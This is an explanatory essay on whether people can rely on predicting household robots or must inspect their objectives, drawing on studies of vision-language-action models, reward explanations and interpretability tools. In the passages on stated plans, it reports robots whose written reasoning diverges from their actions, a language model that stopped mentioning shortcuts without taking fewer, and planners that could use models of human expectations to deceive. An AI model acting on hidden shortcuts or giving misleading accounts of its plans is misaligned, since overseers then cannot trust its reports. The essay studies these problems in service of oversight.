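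Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran essentially the rug test on six models. They swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position, where the wrong object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, reached the right object in 42 of 200 attempts.

Either the familiar scene or the wording of the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place. To test which, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three models still moved the arm to the original target's place. The others, including π0.5 in most attempts, moved it to where the newly requested object had been in training.

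The same study shows that a familiar scene can hide the problem. The researchers blocked the direct influence of the instruction on π0.5's actions. By a stricter count, the model then reached moved objects 64 times in 200, up from 29. In the original scenes, the altered model still reached the object 199 times in 200, so watching it there would hardly have revealed the change.

A robot can also look attentive while reaching for the wrong object. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), 69% of 381 attempts by π0.5 under altered conditions followed a familiar behaviour, and 27% followed the new requirement at least roughly. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm adjusted to follow it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, it adjusted to follow the wrong one in all nine tests. Someone watching it correct its course would naturally think it knew what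 it was looking for.

Prohibitions also failed in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026), which tested them on one model, OpenVLA. When told not to do a task, OpenVLA did it anyway in 95 of 120 attempts (79%) and stalled in the rest. With ordinary instructions, it completed 78% of tasks. Srivastava and Aqlan call this goal misgeneralisation, though the model had never seen a negative instruction while learning these tasks. Under either explanation, telling a household robot "don't touch the medicine" could send its arm to the medicine.

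These policies learned from a few fixed scenes, where an object's position identified it as well as its appearance did. More varied training should make policies rely less on position, and homes vary more than LIBERO does. But the problem also appears outside deliberately altered simulations of one model. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), which covers four models and includes experiments with real robots, also reports that policies mostly kept their original target when the instruction changed.

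The danger for the supervisor in the kitchen comes when someone swaps the mug and the medicine. Legible motion could still show where the arm was going if its planner aimed for clarity, though a planner can also make motion suggest the wrong goal. But after a hundred correct reaches, the supervisor may be 99% sure that the arm will fetch the mug. Under the observer model, with the same assumed values as before, when the gripper touched the bottle they would be only 60% sure that the arm was going for the medicine, whether its path was straight or bent.

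## Whether predictability can replace inspecting the objective

A supervisor who has seen a robot arm reach correctly for a mug a hundred times may trust it, even if it has only learned to grasp whatever stands in the mug's usual place. More watching won't reveal this until someone moves the mug. An engineer might find out sooner by examining the robot's software, but how much they learn depends on how its makers built it.

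### Reading a reward function

A robot is easiest to inspect when engineers wrote its cost function by hand. Suppose the wheeled robot that goes round the living-room rug has such a function, with a penalty of 1 per metre travelled and 3 for crossing a rug. Anyone who can read the code can see that the robot goes round because crossing the rug is penalised, and not just because it is keeping to its training route. Watching a thousand ordinary trips could not show this. The code reliably shows what the program calculates, but not what the robot perceives. If the robot misidentifies a thin rug in its camera image as bare floor, the program will not apply the penalty.

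Other robots learn their reward function from people's choices or corrections. If engineers chose the features, they can still print the weights and the robot's uncertainty about them. Habibian and colleagues summarise what such a robot has learned by the average and spread of each feature across the paths it might choose. For their dish-stacking arm, the distance from the stack might be 0 with no spread, and the carrying height 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. The arm has then learned where to put the dishes but is uncertain how high to carry them. The person teaching it can't see these numbers unless the robot displays them.

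A reward model built from a deep neural network is much harder to understand, because the network forms its own features, which people may have no words for. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) note that explaining such a reward directly may be infeasible.

Even a readable reward function may not help someone predict the robot. To predict the rug robot, a reader only has to add up the penalties for two routes. With ten features and hundreds of routes, nobody could do this in their head. Sanneman and Shah therefore proposed testing people's understanding in four ways:

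- People describe in their own words how the robot decides.
- They pick out the robot's features from a list and give them weights.
- They choose the best of several movements.
- They demonstrate the movement they think the robot would consider best.

The score for the demonstration is

1 − (reward of best path − reward of person's path) / reward of best path

so someone whose path earns 8 when the best path earns 10 scores 0.8.

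Sanneman and Shah expected that showing people a reward's features and weights would work better for simple rewards, and that showing them examples of behaviour would work better for complex ones. The results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) seem to count against the second prediction. People understood less and their workload rose as the number of features grew, but showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, although complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. Combining features into a few broader concepts was the next most effective method, and it reduced workload when the reward was complex.

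Non-experts may need more than one kind of explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well 124 people understood a program that played a simple strategy game. One aid highlighted what most affected the program's choices, and another used bars to show the predicted rewards of each kind. Understanding improved significantly only when people had both aids.

Knowing a robot's reward also seems different from knowing its behaviour. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed people's scores on four measures of how closely their idea of a robot's reward matched the actual one. The scores reflected two separate components, one for the reward's features and weights and the other for the behaviour that follows from them. This suggests that a person could predict a robot well while being wrong about its objective, or know the objective and still predict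 the robot badly.

### Looking inside a learned policy

A vision-language-action model usually has no separate objective that a person could read. It has millions or billions of numerical weights, and only specialists with access to them can inspect it. They look for patterns in its activations, the numbers it calculates as it turns an image and an instruction into a movement. They then change the activations to see whether the movement changes too.

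In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "up", and fixed them at chosen values while the robot worked. In simulation, activating "fast" neurons moved the arm about 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones. On a real arm, "low" neurons produced the lowest carrying paths and "slow" neurons the slowest planned movements, but "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can change between tasks and models.

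Newer methods check their labels more strictly. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They named a feature, for example "gripper closing next", only if the name was true almost every time the feature was active, and checked this again on new recordings. They also forced individual features on to see whether the robot made the named movement. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement in the model OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm did so from at most 25% to at least 92%.

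These features can help explain a failure that looks ambiguous from outside. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for closing is active but the feature for being near the bowl is not, the program reports that the robot decided to close too early. On the model π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' failure alarm also scored 0.991 at telling failing attempts from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

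But the names come from a list the researchers fixed in advance. The list includes facts about the present task, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl, but not priorities, such as whether a clear counter matters more than leaving medicine alone. It is also unclear how many features keep their meaning in new scenes. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study by Swann and colleagues that classed at most one feature in ten as general, though they attribute that result to how the study built and named its features.

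An alarm can also work without named features. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far a model's activations are from those its training data produces, which can reveal a failure even when the robot's movements look consistent. A supervisor would know that something was wrong but not what it was.

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model acts on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models. A simple program could tell from each model's activations, with over 99% accuracy, what type of instruction the model had received, such as a normal one, a blank or a prohibition. Yet four of the five models mostly ignored the instruction when the scene alone made the task clear. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 attempts, so an inspector who found the prohibition in its activations would have been wrong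 to conclude that the robot would obey.

Grant and colleagues also came close to answering whether an arm is aiming for an object or a location. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then fed them back into the model while it was looking at a different scene. The model followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials. They repeated this on a real arm after moving the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, even when that meant grasping the wrong block or empty air. Without the recorded activations, it went to the new position. The part of the network they recorded therefore seems to store positions instead of objects, while other parts help choose the goal. The result may not apply to every model, since two of the other models followed the recorded task only a little over half of the time.

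Inspection tools can mislead. Grant and colleagues found that a simplified version of π0.5's activations could preserve more than 95% of their variation and still cut the robot's success rate from 90% to 3%. A simplified version can therefore look accurate but leave out what the robot needs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions and then restored parts of the original activations to see which ones mattered. A faster method of estimating this agreed closely with the full test on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5. An inspector would have to validate such a method again for each new model.

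Wulff and Cangelosi also found that both models' planned movements changed relatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. If someone asks for a mug that is still in the dishwasher, a robot using either model might still reach for something else.

### When a robot states its plan

Some robots write out a plan before they act, which lets anyone inspect them without tools. The plan is useful for oversight only if the robot follows it.

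*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot's movements often don't match its written plan, even when the plan is right. On familiar simulated tasks, the robot's plans were always correct, and most failures came from its movements. For example, it might plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. To reduce such mismatches, the researchers had the robot generate ten possible sequences of movements and simulated the result of each. A separate AI model then compared the results with the plan, and the robot carried out the first sequence that passed. This helped most when the researchers changed the camera angle and background, where success was 45%, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. A household robot would need a good simulation of the kitchen to do the same, and the checking model also makes mistakes.

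The mismatch can be worse in emergencies. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, gave an appropriate written response in 16.9% of cases and planned an appropriate path in 15.4%. It did both, with the reasoning supporting the manoeuvre, in only 4.6%. In one scene with a cyclist, it wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down, while another model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. These percentages are rough, because an AI model judged the answers and none of the driving models had trained on artificial images.

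Plans do influence actions in some systems. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that when a model reasoned before acting, replacing its reasoning with an incorrect version strongly affected its decision. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that correcting a robot's written plan only partly restored the robot's success rate. *Fast ECoT* (2025) offers a way to measure this influence by comparing the action a robot takes after part of its reasoning with the action it takes after all of it. If the two actions are almost the same, the rest of the reasoning had little effect.

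*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that leading models failed tests of whether they connected words to objects and planned steps in order. A written plan can affect a robot's actions without fully explaining them.

Developers can train robots to give more consistent explanations. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model when its description of the scene, its reasoning and its path agreed. In tests on German roads, all three agreed 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model trained only to drive accurately. The rewarded model's path error was about 4% larger. However, the researchers acknowledge that a model could write a consistent explanation and still choose its action in some other way. Training on the text could also hide problems. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026)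 that accidentally penalising shortcuts in a language model's written reasoning made the model mention them less often, but not necessarily take fewer.

### The case for relying on prediction

If inspection is this difficult, a household might prefer to rely on predicting the robot:

1. A robot can harm people only through its behaviour.
2. If people can predict that behaviour accurately and early enough, they can prevent the harm.
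3. So people who can predict a robot well enough don't need to know its objective.

The first premise is true if behaviour includes everything the robot does or fails to do. A robot could cause harm by not bringing someone's medicine, or by sending a video of their bedroom to the wrong person. Watching the robot move would not help anyone foresee the second harm, so predicting how its arm will move is only part of predicting what it will do.

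The second premise requires both accurate predictions and a person who can act on them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of early versions of Tesla's driver-assistance system. They seemed to be designed on the assumption that drivers could return to full alertness and take over whenever the system met a situation it couldn't handle.

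Predictability can replace inspecting the objective if people can predict what the robot will do in every situation where it might do harm. This may be realistic for a machine that repeats one movement inside a fenced area, but it is much less realistic in a home, where people and objects move around and the robot's tasks change.

### Why a good record isn't enough

Predictions based on past behaviour are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour until something changes. The change can be very small. Grant and colleagues describe a robot that reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but put the soup on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. Someone who had watched only the successful attempts would have had no reason to expect this.

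Rare failures are a problem even if nothing in the kitchen changes. After n reaches without a mistake, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred good reaches therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, a family would have to see 30,000 reaches without a mistake, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. If a software update changed the robot's behaviour, they might have to start again. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean a mistake every day for the robot Rachman and colleagues consider, which might make 10,000 movements a day.

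People may also overestimate how well they can predict a robot, because they tend to remember helpful motion as predictable.

Another objection is that people often predict a robot's behaviour by guessing its objective, so they haven't avoided the question of what that objective is. The observer model itself starts from a guess about what the robot minimises. A family that expects a robot to go round a child has likewise assumed that its objective includes not hitting people. This matters less for routine behaviour, which people can predict from habit, as they do when they expect a lift to stop at the third floor, but in a new situation they have no habit to rely on.

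A robot might also be predictable because its planner is designed to meet people's expectations. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners that use a model of what a person expects and either choose behaviour that fits it or explain why the robot will do something else. They point out that a robot could use the same model to deceive people. A robot with such a model could look equally predictable under many different objectives, as long as meeting expectations interfered little with pursuing them.

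### What inspection can't replace

These objections don't show that inspection would predict the robot better. Someone who reads a cost function still has to work out what it implies for a particular kitchen. Nobody can yet read the full objective of a vision-language-action model, and the best tools mostly reveal the current movement, the robot's position or whether a known task is failing. A family that had used a robot for a year would probably predict its ordinary behaviour better than an engineer who had studied its activations but never seen it work.

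Inspection is also too slow for someone standing next to the robot. An average person, when surprised, needs 0.6 to 0.9 seconds to stop the arm, so they have no time to read a plan, let alone examine a network. Legible motion helps them decide whether to stop the current reach more than a complete description of the objective would.

Predictability can therefore replace inspection for that decision, but not for deciding whether to leave the robot alone with a child or give it a new task. Whoever makes these longer-term decisions needs some evidence about situations that haven't happened yet. Inspection can provide part of that evidence by suggesting what to test. An engineer who finds that a policy relies on stored positions can move the mug and see what the arm does.

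The table compares the three sources of evidence.

| Evidence | Who uses it, and when | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | A person in the room, during the movement | A reach for the wrong object, if the robot has detected the alternatives | A bad grip, damage along the way, and anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Record of predictable behaviour | The household or manufacturer, before leaving the robot alone or giving it more to do | Frequent mistakes and bad habits in familiar conditions | Rare mistakes, and correct behaviour that depends on things staying the same |
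| Inspection | Engineers or auditors, before release and after an update or accident | Badly chosen weights, missing features and reliance on the wrong cues | New mistakes in perception, problems nobody looks for and features the tools misinterpret |

### A predictable robot with a bad objective

Suppose a wheeled robot carries drinks down a corridor to the living room. Its hand-written cost function adds 1 for each second of travel and 2 for each collision. A chair is often in the way, and going round it takes an extra second. Since that adds less to the total than a collision would, the robot always goes round. After 500 trips without a bump, the family is confident that it avoids obstacles.

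A toddler sits down in the corridor, and toys block the space on either side. The only other route goes through the dining room and takes six seconds longer. The robot's objective penalizes the detour by 6 and a collision by only 2, so the robot drives into the child.

The robot's record gave no warning, because no earlier detour had taken more than two seconds. Legible motion would have confirmed that it was going to the living room. Someone in the corridor might have noticed that it wasn't turning and stopped it, but a parent in the kitchen could not have. An engineer reading the cost function could have seen that a collision counted the same as two seconds' delay, whether the robot hit a chair or a child. The engineer would still have had to think of a blocked corridor, but such a low penalty should have prompted them to look for cases like this.

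If the robot had used a learned policy, the engineer would have had no penalty to read, but could still have put a doll in the corridor, blocked the sides and watched what the robot did.

### A good objective with confusing motion

Suppose the arm in the kitchen has correctly recognised the mug and the medicine, and its cost function heavily penalises touching the medicine. But its planner also minimises joint movement, which makes the hand swing left before it turns towards the mug. Halfway to the mug, the hand is 10 cm to the left of the straight path.

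Under the observer model, with the same assumed values as before, a supervisor who starts out 90% sure that the arm will fetch the mug would now see a 31% chance that it is going for the medicine, compared with 6% at the same point on a straight reach. If they follow the earlier advice to stop the arm when the chance reaches 25%, they will stop a safe reach.

Inspecting the objective would show that the robot's priorities were right, but this would be little help to a supervisor watching its hand swing towards a medicine bottle. The engineer should make the hand's path more direct and keep the penalty for touching the medicine unchanged. Until then, the supervisor may keep interrupting good reaches, or get used to the swing and ignore it when the arm is actually reaching for the medicine.
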